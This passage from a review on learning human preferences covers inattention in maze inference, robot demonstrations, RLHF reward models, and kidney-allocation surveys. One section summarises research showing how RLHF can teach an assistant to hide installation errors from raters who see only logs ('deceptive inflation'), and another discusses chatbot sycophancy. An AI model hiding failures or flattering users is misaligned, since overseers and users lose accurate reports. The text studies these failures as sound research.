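| Knows about notches, prefers pink | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.002 |
| Knows about notches, prefers yellow | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.045 |
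| Doesn't know, prefers pink | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857 |
| Doesn't know, prefers yellow | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.045 |

An observer who considers all four walkers is about 90% sure that the walker prefers pink. One who assumes everyone knows about the notches can use only the first two rows, and is 95% sure that the walker prefers yellow. Rane and colleagues found the same contrast with their full models, where the standard model was confidently wrong and the joint model was right.

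The joint model depends on the maze where the walker could reach pink without a notch. With only the other two mazes, the last three walkers in the table would be equally likely, and the observer in this calculation would give pink a probability of 33%. The observer needs at least one situation in which overlooking the notches doesn't change what the walker can reach.

Rane and colleagues also showed the paths to 100 people. In the hardest case, 70% correctly answered that the walker preferred pink, and in the other three cases at least 98% were right. People's answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint model's and 0.76 with the standard model's, but each correlation is based on only four cases. People had read in the instructions that walkers might not notice the notches, so the experiment does not show that they would have considered this possibility unprompted.

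The paper gives an upper limit on how much a learner could lose by assuming that a person noticed everything. The limit rises with the size of the rewards, how far ahead the person plans, and how much the construal differs from the real world. It can be too loose to be useful. Suppose rewards on the icy road lie between −100 and 100, and each step counts 10% less than the one before. For a driver who leaves out the ice, the formula gives a limit of 7,200 points, although no two plans could differ by more than 2,000.

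The observer in this study knew in advance that notches were the only thing a walker might overlook. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that real situations have countless features and that their simple model would not be enough for them. The next section describes work on robots in which Merker and colleagues allow for several features by giving each its own level of attention.

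## A robot arm near a laptop: asking about neglected features

Suppose someone teaches a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table by physically guiding it. The cup stays upright every time, but it passes close to a laptop on some runs and stays well clear on others. Merker and colleagues point out that these demonstrations cannot show whether the person does not care about the laptop or neglected it while concentrating on the cup. They propose that the robot name the feature in doubt and ask for more demonstrations.

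Unlike the observer in the maze study, the robot has several candidates to consider, but it can ask only about features on its list.

### Where the list comes from

Early methods, such as Abbeel and Ng's, relied on a designer to list the features by hand. These methods assumed that the list was complete and that the demonstrator attended to everything on it. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) argue that for most real tasks nobody can list every relevant feature in advance.

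In *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010) had a program build the features from a large stock of simple components, using only those relevant to the example behaviour. They tested it on simulated highway driving, where one example driver, the "outlaw", drove fast except near police cars. The outlaw and the program's imitation both averaged a speed of 2.38 on the paper's scale, while Abbeel and Ng's method, which could not discard irrelevant components, averaged 1.06. But Levine and his colleagues assumed that the examples came from an optimal driver. If a driver who cared about police cars had failed to notice them, the program would have left police cars out of the reward.

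People can also teach a robot a feature directly. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu and colleagues, 2020), a person teaches "closeness to the laptop" by starting with the arm right above the laptop and moving it steadily away. Each position is farther from the laptop than the one before, so a movement with 21 recorded positions gives 210 ordered pairs. A neural network then learns to score the positions so that each pair is in the right order.

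The robot asks for this kind of teaching when someone pushes the arm in a way the known features explain badly. If a much smaller push would have changed those features just as much, the person was probably trying to change something else. Bobu and colleagues assume that people who step in know what they are correcting. The method can therefore find a feature missing from the robot's list, but not one the person has overlooked, because someone who hasn't noticed the laptop won't push the arm away from it.

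In *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection*, Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues (2024) describe a program that selects features automatically. It estimates how probable each demonstrated path is and keeps the features that best predict this probability, assuming that experts take high-reward paths more often. In one simulated running task, the reward it recovered had a correlation of 0.78 with the true reward. All the experts were trained programs, though. If a human demonstrator neglected a feature, that feature would do little to predict their paths, so the program would tend to discard it.

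### Spread as a sign of neglect

Merker and colleagues start from a list of features and try to work out which ones the demonstrator neglected. They use the model from the flats, with a separate attention number for each feature, though their numbers can exceed 1. The coffee task has four relevant features: the cup's tilt, its height above the table, its distance from the laptop and its distance from a person standing nearby. Simulated demonstrators on this task had an attention of 80 to some features and 0 to the rest.

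The method relies on how much each feature varies between demonstrations. Someone who is trying to keep the cup away from the laptop will usually keep it at a similar distance each time, while someone who isn't will produce a wide range of distances. What counts as a wide range depends on the feature and the table, so the researchers simulated demonstrators for every possible combination of attended features. For each feature, this gave them one distribution of spreads for demonstrators who attended to it and another for those who didn't.

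The program compares the spreads in a real set of demonstrations with these two distributions. Suppose the spread in laptop distance is eight times as probable if the demonstrator neglected the laptop as if they attended to it. For the nearby person, the height and the tilt, the ratios are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. If all 16 possible sets of neglected features were equally likely beforehand, the most probable set is now the laptop alone, at 41%, followed by the laptop and the nearby person, at 21%. The program acts only on the most probable set, so the robot would ask about the laptop but not the nearby person, even though there is a one in three chance that the demonstrator neglected that person.

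A wide spread is evidence that a feature's effective weight is near zero, but a near-zero weight can come from indifference as well as neglect. Merker and colleagues accept this and treat a wide spread only as a reason to ask about the feature.

A narrow spread can also mislead the robot. Someone who swings the arm the same way every time out of habit will keep a steady distance from a laptop they never thought about, and the robot will not ask about it. The method also assumes that the features' spreads are independent given which features the demonstrator attended to, but features can depend on each other. When simulated demonstrators ignored the cup's height, the robot still did well from the start, apparently because attending to the other three features tended to produce good heights.

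### Naming the laptop

Once the program has picked the laptop, the robot says, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop," and asks for new demonstrations. The statement works as an attention shifter, much like the tags that showed shoppers the price with tax.

The program then estimates one set of value weights from the old and new demonstrations together, but assumes different attention in each:

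| | Assumed attention to the laptop | Assumed attention to the other features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old demonstrations | Low | High |
| New demonstrations | High | Low |

Treating all the demonstrations alike would let the old ones pull the laptop's estimated weight towards zero. With these settings, the estimate depends mostly on the new demonstrations. A person who really is indifferent to the laptop should keep passing it at all distances even after the robot has mentioned it, so the estimated weight should stay near zero.

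Merker and colleagues first tested the method on simulated people, who gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features and then up to five more. To score a learned reward, the researchers used it to pick the 20 best paths from a test set and checked how good those paths were under the true reward. When the simulated people neglected one feature, asking about the feature the program picked worked better than asking about random ones, no matter which one they neglected. It worked almost as well as asking about the feature they had actually neglected. When they neglected two, the program's picks still did better than random ones, but how much better depended on the pair.

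These simulated people behaved exactly as the method assumes. They attended fully to the features the robot named and ignored all others. The researchers expect real people to pay less attention to the other features, but not to ignore them completely.

### Twelve people and a real arm

Twelve people then guided a real robot arm carrying a mug. Each taught it under three conditions. In one, the robot just asked for demonstrations. In another, it first showed how it would do the task. In the third, it named the neglected feature. In each condition, everyone gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks. The neglected feature was distance from people in one task and distance from the laptop in the other.

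The first column of results shows how much the new demonstrations changed the learned reward's score, on a scale where the best and worst test paths are 1 apart. The other columns show what people said they had emphasised, as counts out of 24 tasks per condition, which Merker and colleagues report in the published version.

| What the robot did first | Change in score | Only the neglected feature | That and others | Only others |
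| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | −0.018 | 0 | 20 | 4 |
| Showed its own attempt | −0.016 | 1 | 14 | 9 |
| Named the feature | +0.021 | 12 | 11 | 1 |

Naming the feature did significantly better than either alternative, and it was the only condition in which new demonstrations helped. But it was also the only condition in which the researchers assumed that attention differed between the old and new demonstrations. They argue that this is fair because they knew only in that condition what people had been asked to focus on. When they assumed the same attention for all the demonstrations in that condition, the change was −0.017, about the same as in the other two. When they assumed different attention for old and new demonstrations in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly, although naming the feature still did slightly better.

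Most of the gain therefore seems to come from how the program interpreted the demonstrations, not from people giving better ones. Some of it may come from discounting what the old demonstrations implied about the laptop, which the program could do without the robot naming anything. But the study had only 12 people, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from naming the feature.

The self-reports suggest one reason why naming the neglected feature made so little difference. Even when the robot gave no guidance, participants said they had emphasised that feature in 20 of the 24 tasks. The old demonstrations were a fixed set that the participants had not given, so they may have had little neglect of their own to correct.

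Naming a feature changed how people moved the arm. They became less consistent on the features the robot hadn't named, as expected if they were paying less attention to those. But they differed more from each other on the feature it had named. The average distance from the laptop hardly changed, while the standard deviation between participants rose from 0.062 with no guidance to 0.137. Merker and colleagues think some people took the robot's remark as a request to show a safe working distance, and others as a request to stay as far away as possible.

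### Comparing two paths

Giving more demonstrations is hard work for someone who has already struggled to attend to everything. In a follow-up study, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), people instead watched two paths and clicked on the one they preferred. The program keeps what it learned about the features the demonstrator attended to, but discards its estimates for the neglected ones and starts again without assumptions about them. This sensibly avoids treating a neglected feature as one that doesn't matter. The program then chooses pairs of paths that differ mainly on the features whose estimates are most uncertain.

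Another 12 people each answered ten of these questions per task. Restarting the neglected feature and telling people which feature to focus on improved the learned reward about equally when used alone, and most when used together. However, when the robot names a feature, this method also treats each answer as if it depended on that feature alone. Naming the feature may therefore again help both by changing people's answers and by changing how the program interprets them.

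In simulations with one neglected feature, naming that feature helped for the first few questions, but after that the learned reward got worse. Answers about the laptop alone contain no information about how to trade distance from the laptop against keeping the cup upright. Similarly, a letting agent who knows that Ines hates noise still does not know how much rent she would pay to avoid it. Some participants noticed this problem. One was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another preferred to do the balancing themselves.

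### People who really don't mind

In both studies, the researchers told participants all the objectives at the start, including staying away from the laptop, and repeated them before each condition. They wanted everyone to care about every feature, so that any difference between conditions would come from attention. As a result, the robot never asked about a feature that a participant was meant not to care about. The studies show that people can follow a request to focus on something, but not that the request can distinguish people who neglected the laptop from people who don't care whether the arm stays away from it.

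The simulations leave the same gap. Some of them added an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker, which the simulated people did not care about. Before analysing the spreads, the program asked a language model, GPT-5.2, whether each feature was relevant. The prompt told it to say yes only if a typical person would expect ignoring the feature to often lead to a clearly bad outcome, and to say no if this was unclear. The program then dropped the features the model rejected.

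The language model therefore largely determines whether the program treats a person as indifferent or inattentive. When a feature varies widely, the robot asks about it if the model rates it relevant; otherwise the program assumes that the person is indifferent. This is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say every method needs, and it is reasonable for laptops and hot coffee. But it will fail people with unusual concerns. Someone who wants the cup kept away from the bowl that holds their breakfast may forget to show this in their demonstrations, and the robot will never ask about it.

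When the robot does ask, the question may create a preference instead of revealing one. Someone who never minded where the laptop was is told that the robot is uncertain about it and that they should focus on it. They may well start steering around it, because they take the question as a hint or because they want to be helpful. The program would then infer that they had cared all along. (The Ethiopian farmers who were reminded to consider every facility may have responded in the same way.) Having people choose between two paths does not remove this risk. The screen had no option for saying that both paths were equally good, so an indifferent person focusing on the laptop might pick the path further from it every time.

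The simulations assumed that this problem does not occur. When one of the rival methods asked only about irrelevant objects, the simulated person repeated what they had done before. A study could check whether real people do the same by telling half the participants that the laptop is an empty case, then having the robot mention the laptop to all of them.

Merker and colleagues suggest that a robot could first ask whether the uncertain feature matters, and collect demonstrations only if the person says yes. That would let indifferent people say so. The robot would also be relying on what people report, and asking "Does the laptop matter?" hints that it might.

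## Raters of chatbot answers: what a reward model learns from them

Companies that train chatbots learn what people want much as the robot did in the follow-up study, by having them choose between two options. A rater sees a request and two answers, and picks the better answer. The company uses many thousands of these choices to train a *reward model*, a neural network that scores an answer to a request. The company then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly. This procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

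Training adjusts the network until the raters' choices are as probable as possible under the *Bradley-Terry model*:

> P(rater picks A over B) = exp(score of A) / (exp(score of A) + exp(score of B))

This is the formula for the flats, with a single score in place of the weighted sum. If raters pick answer A over answer B 73% of the time, the formula fits their choices best when A's score is 1 point higher than B's.

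The procedure does not record why raters picked an answer. Suppose they choose the longer of two equally accurate answers 60% of the time. The reward model fits these choices best when it scores the longer answer 0.4 higher, so it learns to add points for length. It does this whether the raters wanted more detail, took length as a sign of care, or skimmed both answers. The scores therefore reflect effective weights, pooled across all raters. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) point out in *From Weights to Words* that the standard model treats every difference between two options as an equally plausible cause of the choice. Most people, by contrast, would guess that a student who picked Brown University over Penn State was influenced by small classes and not by alphabetical order.

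### Agreement and length

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) did an early version of policy capturing on these choices. They wanted to know whether raters encourage *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowd-workers had picked the more helpful of two answers. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, then fitted a regression to predict the choices from these features.

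The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices held out from its training data, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though truthfulness also helped.

The other early worry was length, and *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that RLHF relied to a surprising extent on making answers longer. Raters in more recent data still favour longer answers, but how strongly depends on who is rating. According to *SciArena* (2025), the preference was a little over half as strong among researchers judging answers about scientific papers as on Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote.

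Sharma and colleagues' finding about agreement now looks weaker. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, checked whether the user had been right. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a newer dataset with raters from five countries. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, so some raters may have been rewarding accuracy. Sharma and colleagues had included truthfulness as a separate feature, but if GPT-4 sometimes failed to detect that the user was right, their analysis would have attributed some of the effect of truthfulness to agreement.

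Accuracy can't explain everything, though. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap in favour of agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 points in Community Alignment.

A sycophantic chatbot is also poor evidence that raters rewarded sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Before training on comparisons, the models were already at least 92% as sycophantic as they were afterwards. That training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and measure.

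### Causal confusion

A reward model can go wrong even if raters notice everything and judge perfectly. It can rely on a feature that merely accompanied the one the raters used, an error called *causal confusion*. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with simulated robots. A formula took the place of human raters, so the researchers knew exactly what the preferences depended on.

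In one task, a robot had to bring a spoon to a person's mouth. Most example runs approached from the front, so moving the spoon closer to the mouth also meant moving it further back. The reward model learned to reward moving the spoon further back instead of closer to the mouth.

| Position of the spoon | Score for being close | Score for being far back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 cm in front of the mouth | −30 | −30 |
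| 10 cm in front | −10 | −10 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 10 cm behind | −10 | +10 |

After training on 52,326 comparisons, the reward model ranked 97.6% of new pairs correctly. But a robot trained to maximise its score moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head, and even behind it. That robot succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 99% for one trained on the true formula, yet the reward model scored the worse robot higher.

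High accuracy on the new pairs did not show which feature the reward model had learned, because those pairs contained the same coincidence as the old ones. For the same reason, Reynolds could not tell which element his pigeons were using until he showed them the triangle without the red. Here the robot's own training produced the unusual cases, but only after the reward model was in use.

In another task, Tien and colleagues improved the robot's behaviour by removing features irrelevant to the true reward, such as the speed of its joints, but nobody has a list of such features for a chatbot's answers.

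### Finding features without a list

Sharma and colleagues could test only the 23 features they had thought of. Findeis et al. (2025), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, instead had a language model compress a set of comparisons into written principles. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a three-step method that found over one and a half times as many statistically significant preferences as Inverse Constitutional AI.

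First, a program turns each answer in a pair into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and subtracts one embedding from the other. The researchers then train a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that reconstructs each difference from a small set of features. The network has 32 features but uses only about four per pair, which encourages each feature to represent a recognisable kind of difference. This step doesn't use the raters' choices.

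Next, GPT-5 describes each feature in words, for example "uses emojis", based on five pairs in which the feature is strong. A smaller model uses only this description to label 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop any feature whose labels don't match the autoencoder's numbers.

The last step is a regression that estimates how much each remaining feature changes an answer's chance of winning, holding length constant.

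Movva and colleagues applied this to seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems. The table shows some of the results. PRISM is the dataset that Chen and colleagues used to compare people's stated priorities with their ratings.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 points |
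| | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
| | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

The first step is useful even without the rest, because it shows which preferences a dataset could reveal. PRISM's answers came from 21 chatbots and differ mainly in tone and in whether they engage with the question. Community Alignment's answers came from one chatbot that the designers had told to express diverse values, and they differ more in content. If the answers never mention the environment, raters' choices can't show whether they care about it, just as choices between equally loud flats can't show whether people care about noise.

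The Community Alignment raters probably penalised mentions of sustainability because they were irrelevant, not out of hostility to environmentalism. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked, and 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on these raters' choices could learn to penalise sustainability itself, even in answers to people who ask about it.

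### From features to reasons

Movva and colleagues' features predicted raters' choices fairly well, scoring 0.672 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a reward model trained on the full text scored 0.766. Three outside researchers judged 41 of 47 predictive features to be helpful. Neither result shows that raters used the features because, as Hoffman warned, a model can predict judgements well from the wrong cues.

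The third check seems to come closer. Some Community Alignment raters had written down why they preferred an answer. In 60.4% of 5,000 comparisons, the explanation matched at least one feature on which the two answers differed. The figure fell to 33.3% when the researchers substituted random features on which the answers did not differ. However, a rater who made up a reason afterwards would also tend to mention a real difference between the answers. The shoppers who explained their choice of identical stockings had no real differences to mention, so their mistake was easy to spot.

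The regression is also limited because it tests one feature at a time and controls only for length. If answers with headings are also better organised, a preference for good organisation can look like a preference for headings. Movva and colleagues say in a footnote that they cannot be sure their features cause people's choices, but add that a reward model can learn a feature whether or not it does.

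They have better evidence about what causes the reward model's behaviour. They took Chatbot Arena pairs in which one answer refused a request and the other typically complied with something harmful, and reversed the recorded choice in up to 1,000 of them. The reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and its performance on other tests did not get much worse. So those choices had been making the reward model less safe. But the experiment changed only the records, so it can't show whether the voters objected to the refusal itself or, say, to its preachy tone. To find out, a researcher would have to show people refusals that differ only in tone.

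Examining the inside of the reward model doesn't help with this either. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) extracts features from inside the reward model instead of from the text of the answers. These features can show what the model responds to, but that may be something that correlates with the raters' reasons rather than the reasons themselves.

Wojtowicz and colleagues studied human participants, who each made 20 choices. A language model proposed ten dimensions that might matter for a kind of choice, such as humour and emotional depth for films, and the program used only those to explain what each person picked. Compared with ten random dimensions, the proposed ones raised accuracy on choices left out of the fitting by 6.8 percentage points for films and 8.1 for moral dilemmas. The method rules out explanations that are implausible according to the language model,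 so it could miss an unusual person's real reasons.

Some participants also saw what the program had inferred from each choice and could confirm or remove each inference. These corrections improved accuracy by a further 4.5 points for dilemmas, so people knew something about their preferences that the program had not learned from their choices. For films, the corrections made no significant difference to accuracy. People still preferred the profiles that included their corrections, which suggests that liking a description of one's tastes is weak evidence that it is accurate.

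### Features that raters might disown

People sometimes reward a feature that they would not defend if someone pointed it out, and length is the one most often suspected. Of the features that Chen and colleagues measured in PRISM, length had the strongest association with ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored about 5.6 points higher out of 100, although the survey did not ask people about length.

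Many raters would probably stand by their preference for longer answers. In written comments, at least 24% of participants asked for a longer or more detailed answer, while 7% asked for a shorter one. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations also gave length less weight later. But participants also perceived longer answers as more factual. Someone who picks a long answer because it looks well researched might change their mind after learning that the extra paragraphs were padding, yet their ratings would look the same as those of someone who enjoys detail.

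On Chatbot Arena, the researchers, not the voters, rejected the preference for sexual or illegal answers over refusals. The voters may have got exactly what they wanted. Reversing their votes may be good policy, but it replaces their judgement with someone else's rather than correcting a lapse of attention.

Some choices may not express a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often make up a response on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Random errors would mostly cancel out in a large group, so they take this as a sign that the inconsistency is biased in a particular direction.

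### Citations that raters could have checked

Raters can also ignore information that they could easily check. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes on answers from chatbots that search the web and cite their sources. For about 800 conversations, a language model checked whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. In a Bradley-Terry regression, the coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. Users seem to have rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones.

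Users may not have opened the links, or they may have opened them and not minded that the citations were irrelevant. Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as purely correlational, so users may instead have liked other qualities of the answers with many irrelevant citations.

Researchers voting on SciArena did favour answers whose citations supported the claims. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 SciArena comparisons made by 102 researchers who had access to the cited papers. An answer one standard deviation ahead in the variety of its sources was 1.8 percentage points more likely to win, while one that far ahead in total citations was 3.5 points less likely to win. Researchers may favour supported claims because they check citations more often than Search Arena's users do, but they probably also care more about citations.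 If Search Arena marked each unsupported citation in red, as the supermarket tags displayed the tax, its users' votes would show whether they care about unsupported citations when they know about them.

### Errors that raters cannot see

Sharma and colleagues gave crowd-workers without internet access pairs of answers to people who had stated a misconception. One answer agreed convincingly with the misconception, and the other corrected it and explained why it was wrong. The workers usually picked the correction, but did so less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. They may have cared about the truth and read both answers closely, but still been unable to tell which was right.

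Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF does in such cases. They assume that raters form a belief about what they can't see and judge each option by its average value under that belief. In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages, and the rater sees only a log. The values below are invented.

| What happened | What the log shows | Value to the rater |
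| --- | --- | --- |
| The installation worked | Success | 10 |
| It failed, and the assistant left the error visible | An error | −5 |
| It failed, and the assistant hid the error | Nothing | −8 |
| The assistant never tried | Nothing | 0 |

Suppose the rater thinks an empty log means a hidden failure 10% of the time and no attempt the other 90%. An empty log is then worth 0.1 × −8 + 0.9 × 0, or −0.8, to the rater. A visible error is worth −5, so under the Bradley-Terry formula the rater picks the empty log over the visible error 98.5% of the time.

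The reward model learns these scores, and the assistant learns from the reward model. If half of all installations fail, leaving errors visible gets an average score of 2.5. Hiding them gets 4.6, although its true value to the rater is only 1. The assistant therefore learns to hide errors, even though the rater hates hidden errors. Leaving errors visible would score higher only if the rater thought that more than 62.5% of empty logs concealed a failure.

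Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. Too much suspicion causes the opposite problem, *overjustification*. In another of their examples, a successful installation normally leaves no message. A rater who suspects that a missing message means the assistant skipped the job will reward long, detailed logs, even though they would rather not read them. They prove that when what the rater sees is fully determined by what happened, training on such ratings can make the assistant worse only through one or both of these problems.

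In the first example, the ratings don't depend on whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried, because the logs are identical in both cases. A researcher who had the full record and fitted a regression might wrongly conclude that the rater was indifferent to hidden errors or hadn't been paying attention.

Knowing the rater's beliefs is not always enough to recover what the rater wants. We can infer from the choices that an empty log is worth −0.8 relative to the other logs, but any pair of values with that average under the rater's beliefs fits equally well. A hidden failure could be worth −8 and no attempt 0, or they could be worth 10 and −2. The second pair would make hiding a failure as good as a successful installation, and no number of further comparisons between logs would rule it out. In the example with the long logs, however, Lang and colleagues show that the ratings and the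 rater's beliefs together are enough.

The researchers tried accounting for the rater's beliefs in four small simulations. With this change, the assistant learned the best behaviour in three of them, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. Standard RLHF failed in all four. But the program was given the simulated rater's exact beliefs, whereas a company would have to find out what each of its raters assumes when a log is empty.

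## Allocating kidneys: when people leave out what they should weigh

In surveys about kidney transplants, some of the listed facts about the patients have no effect on people's choices, even though people can see them all. By contrast, a rater who sees only an empty log cannot weigh an error that the assistant hid. A machine that learns from the survey choices must distinguish facts that people judged irrelevant from facts they overlooked.

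In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. An algorithm finds the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, but several sets often tie. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used the public's moral judgements to break these ties.

The researchers first asked 100 people to name four attributes that an allocation policy morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not. Respondents named age 80 times as something to take into account and 10 times as something not to. The corresponding figures were 53 and 5 for behaviour that affects health, 44 and 9 for general health, and 18 and 5 for having dependents. They kept the first three attributes.

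Another 289 people then chose between every pair of eight invented patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major illness or skin cancer in remission. Freedman and colleagues fitted the Bradley-Terry model to the choices. Its scores imply that people would pick the most favoured patient about 93% of the time over one who differed only in being 70, 91% of the time over one who differed only in drinking more, and 81% of the time over one who differed only in having had skin cancer.

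In simulations, the ordinary algorithm found a kidney for about 62% of patients of each type. With the new tie-breaks, patients of the most favoured type got one nearly twice as often as patients of the least favoured type, while the overall rate stayed about the same.

The first survey measured what came to mind as well as what people thought was right. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that more people might have wanted to count criminal records if asked directly, and that using age as an example in the question probably increased the total for age. Dependents dropped out as a consideration at this stage, so the second survey could not show whether anyone cared about them.

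### What people use and what they think they should use

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people in the United States, asking about specific features as well as inviting suggestions. Twelve thought dependents were relevant. This sample isn't directly comparable with Freedman and colleagues' sample, but we'd expect the difference if many of Freedman and colleagues' participants simply hadn't thought of children.

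The participants then chose between patients in three pairs and explained their reasoning. Most had said that the hours a patient could work after the transplant should not count. One of them had trouble ignoring those hours in the second pair, "even though I said that shouldn't matter", because being able to work suggested a better quality of life. While talking through their choices, four of the 20 participants changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant.

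A program that saw only this participant's choices might wrongly conclude that they value work for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves, for a simple example, that a machine can behave very badly by people's standards if it even slightly confuses what they want with what they use to get it.

Other participants were uneasy about features they did use. Some suspected that they favoured patients with dependents because they were parents themselves, and hoped an AI would be more objective. Reminding these people about the dependents would not help, since they had already noticed them.

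The interviews also revealed good reasons for ignoring a difference. One participant treated having one child and having two as the same, because losing a parent is terrible either way. They also dismissed a two-year difference in waiting time as too small to matter. Their choices alone would look like those of someone who had not read the numbers.

### A model of how people simplify

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built a model that allows for such shortcuts. In the model, a person first edits each feature, for example by discarding it or by reducing the number of dependents to "some" or "none". They then combine the edited features, for example by adding up points. How they edit one feature can depend on the value of another.

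The researchers fitted the model separately to 55 people from two earlier surveys and to five simulated people who used shortcuts like those from the interviews. The table shows how often three kinds of model correctly predicted choices not used in the fitting.

| Model | First survey | Second survey | Simulated people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Weighted sum | 90% | 89% | 85% |
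| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The two-stage model clearly outperformed the weighted sum only on the simulated people, whose shortcuts the researchers had chosen. For real people, its main advantage is that it describes a process they could recognise and check, although accurate predictions don't show that they follow that process.

According to the model, past crimes hardly mattered to one real participant, and years of life gained mattered only if the patient had no dependents. Cousins and colleagues say that people discard a feature because they consider it irrelevant, but this participant may have overlooked the criminal records.

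### Different answers on different days

The data came from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024). Participants saw 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the pairs appeared in every session. In the second survey, people departed from their usual answer less than 1% of the time on the easy repeated pairs and 12% to 14% of the time on the controversial ones.

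Haste doesn't seem to explain why people changed their answers. On one controversial pair of patients, people took an average of 13.7 seconds to give their less usual answer and 9.1 seconds to give their usual one. They changed their answers more often when their other choices implied that they valued the two patients almost equally. The standard choice model predicts this even if attention and values stay fixed, since someone with an 86% chance of choosing one patient will choose the other 14% of the time.

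A larger survey found signs that the way people decide can also change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) analysed the choices of 404 people who each completed at least three sessions, with each patient described by eight features. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session. The 196 people with the most stable answers to repeated pairs tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on.

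When people's choices about who should get a kidney change, they may have become tired and stopped reading everything, or they may have worked out what they think. Keswani and colleagues argue that a machine should ignore the first kind of change and follow the second, but that the choices alone don't show which kind it is.

Some participants also reported how much each feature had influenced them. These reports differed most from the fitted models among people with stable answers, although the difference between groups was only borderline significant. This was apparently because people with stable answers named more features than their choices reflected. If their reports reflect what they think should count, the people whose choices are easiest to predict may neglect the most by their own standards. A company that kept only its most consistent raters could make its data worse in this respect.

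### Rewards with something missing

Suppose Maya thinks a kidney should go to the patient with the higher score, with 0.2 points for each year of life the transplant would add and 0.1 points for each year the patient has already waited. In practice, she overlooks the waiting time.

| | Years gained | Years waiting | Total as Maya chooses | Total if she noticed everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
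| Patient A | 12 | 1 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Patient B | 10 | 9 | 2.0 | 2.9 |

Under the standard choice model, Maya picks A 60% of the time, but would pick B 60% of the time if she noticed the waiting times. A learner that treats her failure to notice waiting times as indifference to them assigns waiting time a weight of zero. If it then always picks the patient with the higher score, it chooses A every time, repeating a mistake that Maya makes only 60% of the time.

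The harm can be much greater when a machine can change the world instead of just choosing between patients on a list. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) studies a machine whose reward omits some of the attributes a person cares about. In the paper's model, more of any attribute is better for the person, but resources are limited, so the machine can increase the attributes in its reward by taking resources from the others.

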